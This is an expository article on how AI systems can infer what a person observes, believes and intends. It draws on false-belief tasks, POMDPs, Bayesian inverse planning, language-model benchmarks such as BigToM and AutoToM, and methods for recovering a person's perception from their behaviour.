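# Theory of mind in AI systems: inferring what a person observes, believes and will do

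## What it means to infer what someone sees, believes and will do

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and perceptions to others and to use those states to predict their behaviour. In a simple example, a woman keeps her keys and gloves in the hall drawer. While she is in the shower, her flatmate moves the keys to a hook by the door. Ten minutes later, the woman comes out in her coat and walks to the drawer.

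Anyone who watched all this can explain why she walks to the drawer. She did not see the keys move, so she thinks they are still there and goes to get them. This explanation relies on guesses about what she could observe, what she believes and how she acts on her beliefs. The onlooker cannot check any of these guesses by looking, and any of them could be wrong. She might have heard the keys clink on the hook. She might have missed the move but still suspect the keys are on the hook, because her flatmate moves them there every week. Or she might know where the keys are and be going to the drawer for her gloves.

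An AI system that helps, teaches or learns from people has to make the same guesses. A home assistant that detected the move should mention the hook if she is mistaken, but it has no reason to interrupt if she is fetching gloves. Her first few steps look the same in both cases. When a pupil gives a wrong answer, a tutoring program has to work out whether the pupil misread the question, believes a false rule, or made a slip while applying a correct one.

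### The term and the classic test

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) credited an animal with a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a human actor failing to reach some bananas, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff admitted that this result could not show how she was choosing. She might have been completing a sequence she knew from her own life, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place.

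The results of any experiment of this sort may also have a simpler explanation. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that someone who knows the chocolate is in the basket, and sees another person looking for food, may expect that person to try the basket just because the chocolate is there, without thinking about anyone's mind. As long as people's beliefs are true, the facts and the beliefs predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ when a belief is out of date, which is why the example needs the flatmate to move the keys.

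The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. The object was then moved, and the children had to point to where the character would look for it on returning. In tests like this, called false-belief tasks, the right answer depends on the character's outdated belief rather than on where the object really is. According to the abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. The cognitive science encyclopedia OECS also reports that children worldwide go from being consistently wrong to consistently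 right, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still disagree about whether infants understand false beliefs, and they doubt that apes do.

Premack and Woodruff put off asking how accurate or complete the chimpanzee's inferences were, because they thought that too hard to test at the time, and asked only whether she made such inferences at all. For AI systems, it is more useful to ask first what a system can infer about a person and how often it is right. An experimenter can score these inferences against what the person really saw and believed, without deciding whether the system understands minds as people do, which is much harder to determine from behaviour. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models in strategic games, and they caution that identical choices need not come from the same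 inferential process.

We can leave that question open and still ask for more than prediction. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, objects that the field has worked without a formal definition of its subject, and wants a machine theory of mind to explain why people act as well as predict what they do. A program that had only tallied what she did on past mornings could predict that she would walk to the drawer, but without a explanation of why she goes there, it could not work out what to tell her.

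### The loop from the world to belief to action

The guesses in the keys case are part of a cycle that repeats as long as a person is doing anything. The symbols below are close to standard.

| Symbol | Name | In the keys case |
|---|---|---|
| s | state of the world | where the keys are, where she is |
| o | observation | what reaches her eyes and ears |
| O(o\|s) | observation channel | the rule that the bathroom wall blocks her view of the hall |
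| b | belief state | the probabilities she gives to "drawer" and "hook" |
| g | goal | to have the keys, or the gloves |
| π(a\|b,g) | policy | her way of choosing where to go |
| a | action | walking to the drawer |

The world is in some state s, and a person receives an observation o with probability O(o|s). She uses the observation to update her belief state b. Her policy π(a|b,g) then gives the probability that she takes each action a, given her belief and her goal g. The action changes the state of the world, and the cycle repeats. The true state affects her actions only through what she has observed, so she can act sensibly on a false belief and still end up looking in an empty drawer.

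The standard mathematical form of this cycle is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) developed it for artificial intelligence from earlier work in operations research, using the example of a robot lost in an office building. A POMDP consists of a set of states S, actions A and possible observations Ω, along with three functions. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s,a) gives the value of taking an action in a state. The observation function gives the probability of each observation, which in the 1998 paper depends on both the state and the latest action. The shorter form O(o|s) drops the action, which loses no information as long as the state includes details such as which way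 the person is facing. Models of people usually add a goal that determines the reward, as *MMToM-QA* (2024) does in a system that answers questions about people's behaviour around the house.

A belief state here is a full set of probabilities rather than a single best guess, because uncertainty can change what an agent does. The lost robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its sensible next move is to read a sign, but if it recorded only the likelier floor, it would have no reason to do so. Similarly, when a woman glances at the hook on her way to the drawer, her glance is evidence that she is unsure.

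After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's possible effects on the world. The factor O(o|s′) then gives more weight to states in which this observation was likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which a robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered from the left, with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot starts with a belief of one third on each. An attempt to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, and the robot stays put if it meets a wall. After one attempt to move east, and before the robot looks around, its beliefs for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see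 the goal, so it rules out the third square and rescales the rest, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the rightmost square rises to 0.736, so not seeing the goal has helped make it fairly confident of its position.

The same formula applies to the woman in the shower. What she sees there is equally likely wherever the keys are, so the observation factor doesn't change her belief. The sum can still change it if she expects things in the hall to move because she knows her flatmate's habits. So we can't conclude that she believes the keys are where she left them just because she didn't see them being moved.

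Kaelbling and colleagues also note that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state of the world. An assistant that knew her belief state would not also need to know what she saw and did that morning. People do not compute their beliefs exactly this way, so the update rule is an assumption about them.

### Forward and inverse problems

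A person's beliefs depend on what they perceive and what they already believed, and help determine what they do. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) stress that an observer can therefore infer beliefs forward from what someone saw or backward from what they did. Their model, Bayesian theory of mind, combines the two through inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule to run a model of planning backwards, from an action to the mental states behind it.

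In the forward problem, the observer knows how a person gets information and has to predict what that person believes, and perhaps what they will do. Most tests of language models take this form. A story reports that someone left the room and that an object then moved, and the model has to say what the absent person believes. A model can easily fail at this because it has read the whole story and has to set aside what the person missed. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) describes the task as two operations. The first selects the recorded events that a given person had access to, and the second uses them to update that person's earlier belief. Both operations take the rules of observation and message delivery as input, so the model does not have to discover how the person learns things. In the paper's household scenarios, for instance, seeing an object overrides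 a message about it, and a belief persists until new evidence arrives.

In the inverse problem, the observer sees only behaviour and has to infer the channel, the belief and the policy from it. A few tests pose part of this problem. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a benchmark of 5,000 short items. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the "forward belief" version, the story states whether Noor saw the swap, and the question is what she believes. In "forward action", the question is what she will do. "Backward belief" leaves out what the character saw and gives an action instead. For example, Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, shows it to be empty and swims off, and Mei then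 dives down to collect it. Her dive implies that she still believes the oyster holds a pearl, and therefore that she didn't see the octopus open it. Gandhi and colleagues consider this the hardest condition because both the percept and the belief are unknown. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses the same three tasks to study models' internal activations.

Mei's case is still fairly easy because the reader knows what she wants, has two possible answers to choose from, and can assume she acts sensibly. An assistant in the hallway often has only a record of where the keys were and where the woman went, and must infer the rest.

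Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, formalize this harder version. They assume that an agent acts well according to its own internal model, which may be wrong, and they describe that model with parameters for the rewards, the transitions and the observation channel. Starting from a guess at these parameters, their procedure fills in the most likely observations, computes the beliefs those would have produced, and checks how probable the recorded actions are under those beliefs. It then adjusts the parameters to make the actions more probable, and repeats these steps. In tests on simulated agents steering towards a briefly visible "firefly" with only a noisy sense of their own motion, the procedure recovered the agents' true parameters to within the error that limited data allow.

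That success depended on knowing a great deal in advance, because the simulated agents were built to belong to the family of models that the procedure searched. Earlier methods had assumed even more. According to *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's values by assuming that the agent's model of the world is known, while inverse optimal control infers the model by assuming that the values are known. Daptardar and colleagues warn that inferring both is in general an ill-posed problem, solvable only under tight enough constraints.

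### Noisy choices, rival explanations and false assumptions

Any such inference needs a rule for how people choose that allows for occasional bad choices. The usual rule is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which a person picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value). At β = 0 she chooses at random. With two actions whose values differ by one unit, she takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Choices that look random to an observer may not be mistakes, however. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive a rule of this form for people who always choose what is best for them, using information that the observer partly lacks.

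A hidden quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and many are not. Rawat and Rust describe how several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the point to an agent's whole model of its world. The woman may walk to the drawer because she wants her keys and didn't see them being moved, or because she saw the move and wants her gloves. More recordings of the same walk will not distinguish these explanations, but other evidence might, such as her face when she finds the drawer without keys.

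A misspecified model is one whose assumptions about the person are false, so more data may not correct its conclusions. Daptardar and colleagues concede that a good fit to real behaviour would not show that the real agent belongs to their class of models. If the home assistant assumes that the woman sees everything that happens in the flat, it will interpret each trip to the drawer as a trip for gloves, and will become more certain of this as it observes more trips.

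## Inferring perception, beliefs and desires together

An assistant can infer whether the woman saw the keys move, what she believes and whether she wants the keys by asking which combinations of answers would explain her walk to the drawer. Bayesian theory of mind does this. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed it in stages. Their 2009 model inferred the goals of agents that could see their whole surroundings, and their 2011 model added beliefs that might be false. The 2017 model by Baker and colleagues also infers what an agent perceived and, where the observer cannot see it, the state of the agent's surroundings.

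### From mental states to actions and back

The simulated agent in the 2017 model follows the usual cycle of perceiving, updating its beliefs and acting. Each step carries a small fixed penalty, so the agent avoids detours with no expected benefit. Inverse planning then calculates how likely the agent would be to take the observed route under each combination of mental states.

For a single action, with b₀ for the belief before the agent looks around and b₁ for the belief afterwards, Bayes' rule gives:

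Pr(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ π(a|b₁,g) · O(o|s) · Pr(b₁|o,b₀) · Pr(b₀,g,s)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all combinations. The last factor, Pr(b₀,g,s), is the observer's prior, or how plausible each combination of initial belief, desire and world state was before the agent moved. Desires here are numbers that give the value of each option to the agent, so the model can represent a second choice as well as a favourite.

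The observation channel O(o|s) is the agent's line of sight. Baker and colleagues compute it from the map as the region the agent could see by turning full circle on the spot, with walls blocking the view. The agent perceives everything in this region. The observer therefore knows the channel exactly, and inferring an unspecified channel is harder. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayesian inference, Pr(b₁|o,b₀), and chooses actions with a Boltzmann-rational policy, π(a|b₁,g). For a longer route, the model repeats the perception, update and action steps while keeping the desires fixed.

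### The keys case in numbers

Suppose the bathroom door was ajar, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the woman did or did not see her flatmate move the keys. Whatever she saw, the observer thinks she wants the keys with probability 0.8 and a pen from the drawer with probability 0.2. If she missed the move, she believes the keys are still in the drawer. She would walk to the drawer with probability 0.05 if she wants the keys and saw them move, and with probability 0.95 otherwise. The observer then sees her walk to the drawer.

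| She wants | She saw the move | Prior | Probability of this walk | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | yes | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| keys | no | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.644 |
| pen | yes | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| pen | no | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.161 |

The products add up to 0.59, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that she did not see the move rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. The probability that she wants the keys falls from 0.8 to about 0.68, because she would probably have gone to the hook if she had wanted the keys and seen the move. The probability that she wants the keys and is wrong about where they are is about 0.64.

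Before the walk, learning what she wanted would have told the observer nothing about what she saw, but after it, evidence about one changes the probability of the other. If she opens the drawer and takes out a pen, wanting the pen explains her walk without a false belief, and the probability that she missed the move drops from 0.81 back to 0.5. If the observer instead learns that she did see the move, the probability that she wants the keys drops from 0.68 to 0.17.

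An assistant that kept only the two separate estimates would lose this connection. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.68 gives 0.55, which understates the chance that she needs to hear about the hook. The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. If the observer had been 90% sure that she saw the move, the probability that she wants the keys and holds a false belief would have been only 0.25 after the same walk, and the pen would have been the more likely explanation.

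### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's judgements of simple animations. In these, a student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, which might hold a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. In one animation, he leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and returns to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The model made the same inferences, although the Mexican truck never appears on the screen. A preference for Korean food would not explain why he walked past the first truck, and a preference for Lebanese food would not explain why he left the second.

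In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios, which varied the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the route. They analyzed 73, leaving out five in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did.

In the second experiment, participants could not see the food carts, but they knew that the student preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The 176 participants used his route to judge how likely each of the six possible cart arrangements was in 19 scenarios. In one scenario, he looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. This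 fits a student who passes up his second choice to look for his first, finds it closed, and turns back.

Baker and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the model and a motion heuristic without mental states. In one reduced version, the student always knew the true state of the world, and in the other, walking carried no penalty. The motion heuristic predicted the ratings directly from cues such as whether he moved towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements on scenarios not used to fit its parameters.

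| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either part of the model also worsened inferences that did not obviously depend on it. Without false beliefs, the model also became worse at inferring desires, because it could not explain a detour as a search for a truck that was not there. Without the assumption that actions take effort, it could hardly infer beliefs at all, because a trip around the building was then no sign that the student expected to find something good there.

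The motion heuristic matched the full model on beliefs in the first experiment, so those ratings alone do not show that an observer needs a model of planning. However, the heuristic's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, and it had ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings. In the second experiment, it needed a new set of 48 weights and still did much worse than the full model. The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also due in large part to broad differences between seven types of scenario, such as whether the student went to look behind the building. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the small differences in people's desire ratings, though they tracked some of the differences in their belief ratings.

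All of these numbers measure agreement with human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no actual beliefs to compare the inferences against. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the model draws the same conclusions as people, who can be wrong about each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in situations where they do not, in which case a model could capture human intuitions very well and share their mistakes. An assistant needs to be right about the actual person, which these experiments could not test.

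### Making the inference affordable

Four combinations fit in a small table, but the number grows quickly. An exact observer must consider every combination of desires, initial beliefs and states of the world, and work out how a rational agent would act in each. Even the planning step is intractable in general when the agent cannot see everything. Baker and colleagues kept their worlds small and used approximate planners. They also suggested that people might save effort by alternating between updating their view of someone's desires while holding the beliefs fixed and doing the reverse.

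Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reduced the computation needed to infer goals by assuming a less capable agent. An observer who assumed a perfect planner would have to compute a complete plan for every possible goal in advance. Their agent instead searches until it reaches a randomly drawn limit, follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

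The observer can then plan a little at a time too. Sequential Inverse Plan Search keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent has moved past its end, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the latest observation. When too few guesses carry most of the weight, the algorithm can replace the weak ones with new ones, so it can return to a goal it ruled out too early.

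This kind of agent can also fail in recognisable ways. In one maze, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still identifies its goal. Methods that add Boltzmann noise to each separate action handle such behaviour less well. In another maze, the agent turns back to fetch a key it had overlooked, and one such method keeps favouring the wrong gem because it treats the retreat as a series of random slips. Observers have to assume some model of how the agent plans, because behaviour alone cannot determine both how well someone plans and what they want.

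Here the experimenters knew the agents' goals, so they could score the inferences against the truth. Three-quarters of the way through the maze puzzles, the new algorithm ranked the correct gem first out of three 74% of the time and took 0.86 seconds per step. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning stayed at chance and took 154 seconds per step, because it could not finish planning for puzzles that large. In a tiny taxi puzzle, where it could finish planning, it scored 92% at the same stage, against 67% for the new algorithm.

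Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran the algorithm on recordings of five people. It ranked the right goal first in 79% of the maze puzzles and in 73% of puzzles that involved stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The sample is small, but unlike the food-truck studies, this experiment tested inferences about real people's goals. The algorithm does not infer false beliefs, because the agent it models always sees the true state of the world.

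### Judging sentences about beliefs

To judge whether a sentence such as "she thinks the keys might be in the drawer" is true, an observer has to connect its words to the probabilities in her belief state. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) made this connection for sentences about a player who collects keys from closed boxes to reach a gem. A language model translated each sentence into a logical formula, and inverse planning then gave the probability that the formula was true. Across 18 puzzles, the results correlated at 0.92 with ratings from 100 participants. However, the player always knew what was in the boxes, so working out the player's beliefs amounted to working out where the keys were.

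*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) then lets the player be ignorant or mistaken. It also gives belief words numerical thresholds, fitted to people's ratings. "Might" requires the player to assign a probability of at least 0.20, "believes" at least 0.75 and "must" at least 0.95. The model's plausibility rating for a sentence changes as the player moves. For "The player believes that box 3 is empty", the rating rises when the player walks away from box 3 and falls when the player later turns back towards it.

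The correlation with human ratings was 0.76 on statements that other participants had written about 20 such puzzles. It fell to 0.10 for a version in which the player always knew the truth, and to 0.40 for a version in which the player moved closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys. The best correlation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, was 0.52, even though its prompt included people's ratings of the other four statements about the same puzzle. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people found unlikely.

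Exact inference was possible here only because Ying and colleagues restricted the player's initial beliefs. They divided the probability in each belief into three equal portions and spread these over the possible worlds. With ten possible worlds, this gives 220 beliefs, while six portions would give 5,005. The restriction also makes the beliefs coarse. Every initial probability is a multiple of one third, so none falls between the fitted thresholds for "likely" (0.70) and "must" (0.95).

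### Letting a language model build the model

In all of this work, researchers decided in advance which hidden variables mattered and which values they could take. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand those decisions to a language model. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, their method proceeds as follows:

1. The language model extracts the states, actions and utterances in order, and identifies what the question asks about.
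2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question, and at first considers only the last moment of the story.
3. It suggests a few values for each hidden variable and estimates the factors in Bayes' rule, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. The method drops values that look very unlikely.
4. Explicit calculation combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.
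5. If the result is too uncertain, the method adds whichever variable helps most: a goal, a belief, an observation or a model of another person's mind. If that is not enough, it goes back one moment in the story and tries again.

To test whether an answer is too uncertain, the method computes a score equal to the negative entropy of the answer minus 0.02 for each hidden variable. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. The method stops once the score reaches −0.693, the score of an even split between two answers before subtracting anything for hidden variables.

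In one story, a florist called Kavya has fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She then starts arranging them into a bouquet. The method's first proposal includes only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks they are fresh, and scores −0.733. Adding her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so the method stops.

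The score rewards confident answers, and a badly chosen model can produce those too. The threshold is also fairly low, since with three hidden variables the method accepts the likelier of two answers once its probability reaches about 0.67. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes misses a relevant variable and ends up with an inadequate model.

On five collections of theory-of-mind questions, the method averaged 82.4% with GPT-4o as its language model, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. It was also compared with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best of these, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaged 74.2%. None of the models was newer than early 2025. Much of the method's lead came from *MMToM-QA*, which contains long records of people searching a house. The method scored 83.0% on that collection, and the best reasoning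 model scored 64.7%. Without it, the method's average lead over Gemini falls from eight percentage points to three.

The flexibility helps. When Zhang and colleagues forced the method to use the same POMDP structure for every question, its average fell to 72.6%. Giving it every moment of every story also lowered its average, to 77.9%, and nearly doubled the text it had to process. But the method had no clear advantage on BigToM's backward-belief questions, such as the one about the pearl diver Mei. It answered about 76% of these correctly, compared with about 79% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

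Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on written captions of seven food-truck scenarios, one of each type. The captions described what the student could see, so the method did not have to infer this from a map. Its estimates correlated with people's original judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.52 and 0.03 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. On scenes from the 2009 study, where the agent could see everything, o3-mini did slightly better than the method, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.93 respectively. o3-mini's difficulty with the food trucks therefore seems to come from the student's limited view.

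In a final test, a simulated helper in a household watched another agent doing chores, inferred its goal and joined in. When *AutoToM* inferred the goals, the helper sped up the work by 27.7%. When GPT-4o proposed them, the gain was 6.8%, hardly more than the 6.3% from choosing goals at random. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of this test because those models needed more than a minute for each step.

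## Working out what a person can observe

In the food-truck studies, Baker and colleagues used a map to work out what the student could see, so they didn't have to infer it. Stories make the task nearly as easy, because a language model judging who saw what can usually read who was in the room. An assistant in the flat has no map or written account, and may not know how well sound carries into the bathroom or whether the woman was listening. It has to use her behaviour to estimate what she can observe.

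### A weak signal or a slip

Suppose that each morning the flatmate leaves the keys in the drawer or on the hook with equal probability. The woman listens from the shower and then says where they are, and she is right 80% of the time. Perhaps the sounds from the hall indicate the right place only 80% of the time, and she always names the place they indicate. Or perhaps she hears perfectly, but one time in five she says "drawer" when she means "hook", or the reverse. Either way, she is right on 80% of drawer mornings and 80% of hook mornings, so an observer could not tell the two explanations apart, however many such mornings they recorded. She would also be right 80% of the time if the sounds indicated the right place 95% of the time and she said the opposite of what she meant one time in six.

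If the sounds are unreliable, an assistant should tell her where the keys are. But if she slips, she already knows where they are, and needs at most a chance to correct herself.

The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak described a similar problem in 1960. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) quotes their example of a man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another. He may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or he may perceive the difference well but like them almost equally. Block and Marschak called these causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and argued that predicting what he will do when only one of them changes requires separating the two.

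Changing the conditions can do this. Suppose the flatmate starts using the hook nine mornings in ten, and the woman knows it. If the sounds are 80% accurate, then even when they suggest the drawer, the probability that the keys are on the hook is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

She therefore says "hook" every time and is always wrong when the keys are in the drawer. If she hears perfectly but sometimes slips, the flatmate's new habit doesn't affect her accuracy, which stays at 80% in both cases.

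| Explanation | Right at equal odds | Right when keys are on the hook (prior 0.9) | Right when keys are in the drawer (prior 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate sounds, no slips | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect hearing, 20% slips | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% accurate sounds, slips one time in six | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last two rows still agree, because sounds that are 95% accurate outweigh a prior of 0.9. She would ignore the sounds only if the prior rose above 0.95. An experimenter could therefore raise the prior in steps and estimate the accuracy of her hearing from the prior at which the sounds stop affecting her answers.

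This reasoning assumes that she knows the new odds and how reliable her hearing is, that she minds both kinds of error equally, and that she slips as often as before. If nobody told her about the new habit, she would keep trusting the sounds, which are 80% accurate, and would look like someone who hears perfectly but sometimes slips.

Experimenters can also vary how clear the signal is. Someone who always stops short of a target may expect it to be near, or may want to avoid overshooting. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found in simulations that testing people at several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate the effects of prior expectations from those of costs, meaning what a person wants to avoid. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), by Straub, Koeppl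 and colleagues, presents a method for tasks that unfold over time, in which people move partly to reach a goal and partly to see better. The method estimates perceptual uncertainty separately from the costs of behaviour, and the paper applies it to two human tasks and to simulations.

### Recovering the channel from a sequence of beliefs

An observer who could read the woman's probabilities would learn much more than her one-word answers reveal. Suppose the keys stay put while she listens, and a sound moves her probability for the hook from 0.5 to 0.8. Her odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so she must consider that sound four times as likely when the keys are on the hook as when they aren't. If the only other sound moves her from 0.5 to 0.2, she treats her hearing as 80% accurate. If she treated it as perfect, each sound would have moved her to 0 or 1.

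*Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to a world that changes. In engineering, filtering means calculating beliefs from observations. Inverse filtering starts from the sequence of posteriors, the beliefs held after each observation, and reconstructs the transition probabilities T(s′|s) used to update them, the channel O(o|s), and the observations themselves.

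The method requires knowing the number of states and the number of possible observations. Mattila and colleagues also make two assumptions about the tables of probabilities for T and O. Every entry must be positive, so that any state can follow any other and any observation can occur in any state. Both tables must have full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The channel would violate this if, for example, two different sounds gave the same evidence about the keys. Both would change her belief in the same way, so a record of her beliefs would not show which one she heard.

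The reconstruction works as follows:

1. The belief update divides by a total. Multiplying through by that total gives equations that are linear in the unknown products O(o|s′)T(s′|s).
2. With five states, each observation has 25 such products, and one change of belief supplies only four independent equations. Updates that follow the same observation share the same unknowns, however, so six sufficiently varied ones determine the products up to a common scale.
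3. The observer does not know which updates followed the same observation. An optimization therefore finds a candidate solution for each update while favouring solutions that coincide. A clustering algorithm groups the candidates, and the observer solves the equations within each group exactly.
4. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the observer can fix the scale and split the products into T and O.
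5. Checking which observation would have turned each belief into the next one recovers the sequence of observations.

The inferred observations have no labels. The observer learns that the woman heard the same thing on Monday and Thursday, and how strongly it pointed to the hook, but not whether it was a clink or a footstep.

In simulations with five states and three observations, about 50 posteriors were usually enough, although a rough theoretical estimate had suggested 375. The method worked there even though some transition probabilities were zero. But the simulated posteriors were exact. A person will round the probabilities she states and may not update by Bayes' rule, so the equations would hold only approximately.

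Usually an observer sees only actions and needs further assumptions to infer the beliefs behind them. Mattila and colleagues assume that the observer knows the loss from every action in every state, that this loss is convex and varies smoothly with the action, and that nothing restricts the choice of action. The losses must also differ enough between states that each action fits only one belief. If the woman sets a slider between "drawer" and "hook", and loses more the further it is from the truth, its position can reveal how likely she thinks each place is. Her walk to the drawer reveals far less, because she would go there whether she was 55% or 99% sure. Mattila and colleagues leave such either-or actions to future work.

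The method also separates someone's real observation channel from the one they think they have. The reconstructed O is the one they use to update their beliefs, and it may be wrong. An observer who knows the true states can estimate the real channel by counting how often each reconstructed observation occurred in each state. With enough data, this estimate becomes more accurate than the other party's own. Mattila and colleagues have an adversary's sensors in mind, but people misjudge their senses too. If the woman's hearing is 80% accurate and she thinks it is 95% accurate, an assistant needs the 80% figure to predict how often she will be misled, and the 95% figure to predict how firmly she will believe what she thinks she heard.

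### What choices reveal about attention

Economists have developed a test that needs only a person's choices and the true state at the time of each choice. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) uses state-dependent choice data, which give the probability of each choice in each true state. Caplin recounts that Ernst Weber collected such data in psychology as early as 1834, by placing a weight in each of a person's hands and asking which was heavier.

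For each choice a, the analyst calculates a "revealed posterior", where μ(s) is the prior probability of state s:

Pr(s|a) = μ(s) Pr(a|s) / Σₛ′ μ(s′) Pr(a|s′)

At equal odds, the keys are on the hook 80% of the time when the woman says "hook", so her revealed posterior for that answer is 0.8. The revealed posteriors and their frequencies make up her revealed information structure, which is the least she must have learned to choose as she did.

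Caplin and Dean then prove that the data could have come from someone who weighs the benefits of information against the effort of attention if and only if the data meet two conditions.

The "no improving action switches" condition requires every choice to be the best one available at its revealed posterior. In the earlier example, with a prior of 0.9 for the hook, perfect hearing and 20% slips, the keys are in the drawer only 31% of the time when she says "drawer". She would do better to say "hook" on all those occasions, so her data fail the condition, which exposes the slips. With equal prior odds, her data pass, just as they would if her hearing were weak.

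"No improving attention cycles" compares attention across decisions. Caplin and Dean imagine someone choosing between an option that pays 10 in one state and an option that pays 20 in the other, where the states are equally likely. She chooses correctly two-thirds of the time. When the 20 falls to 10, she chooses correctly three-quarters of the time, so she has learned more when less was at stake. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise her total expected payoff from 17.5 to about 17.9 without changing the total cost of attention, so her behaviour is not optimal under any cost of attention.

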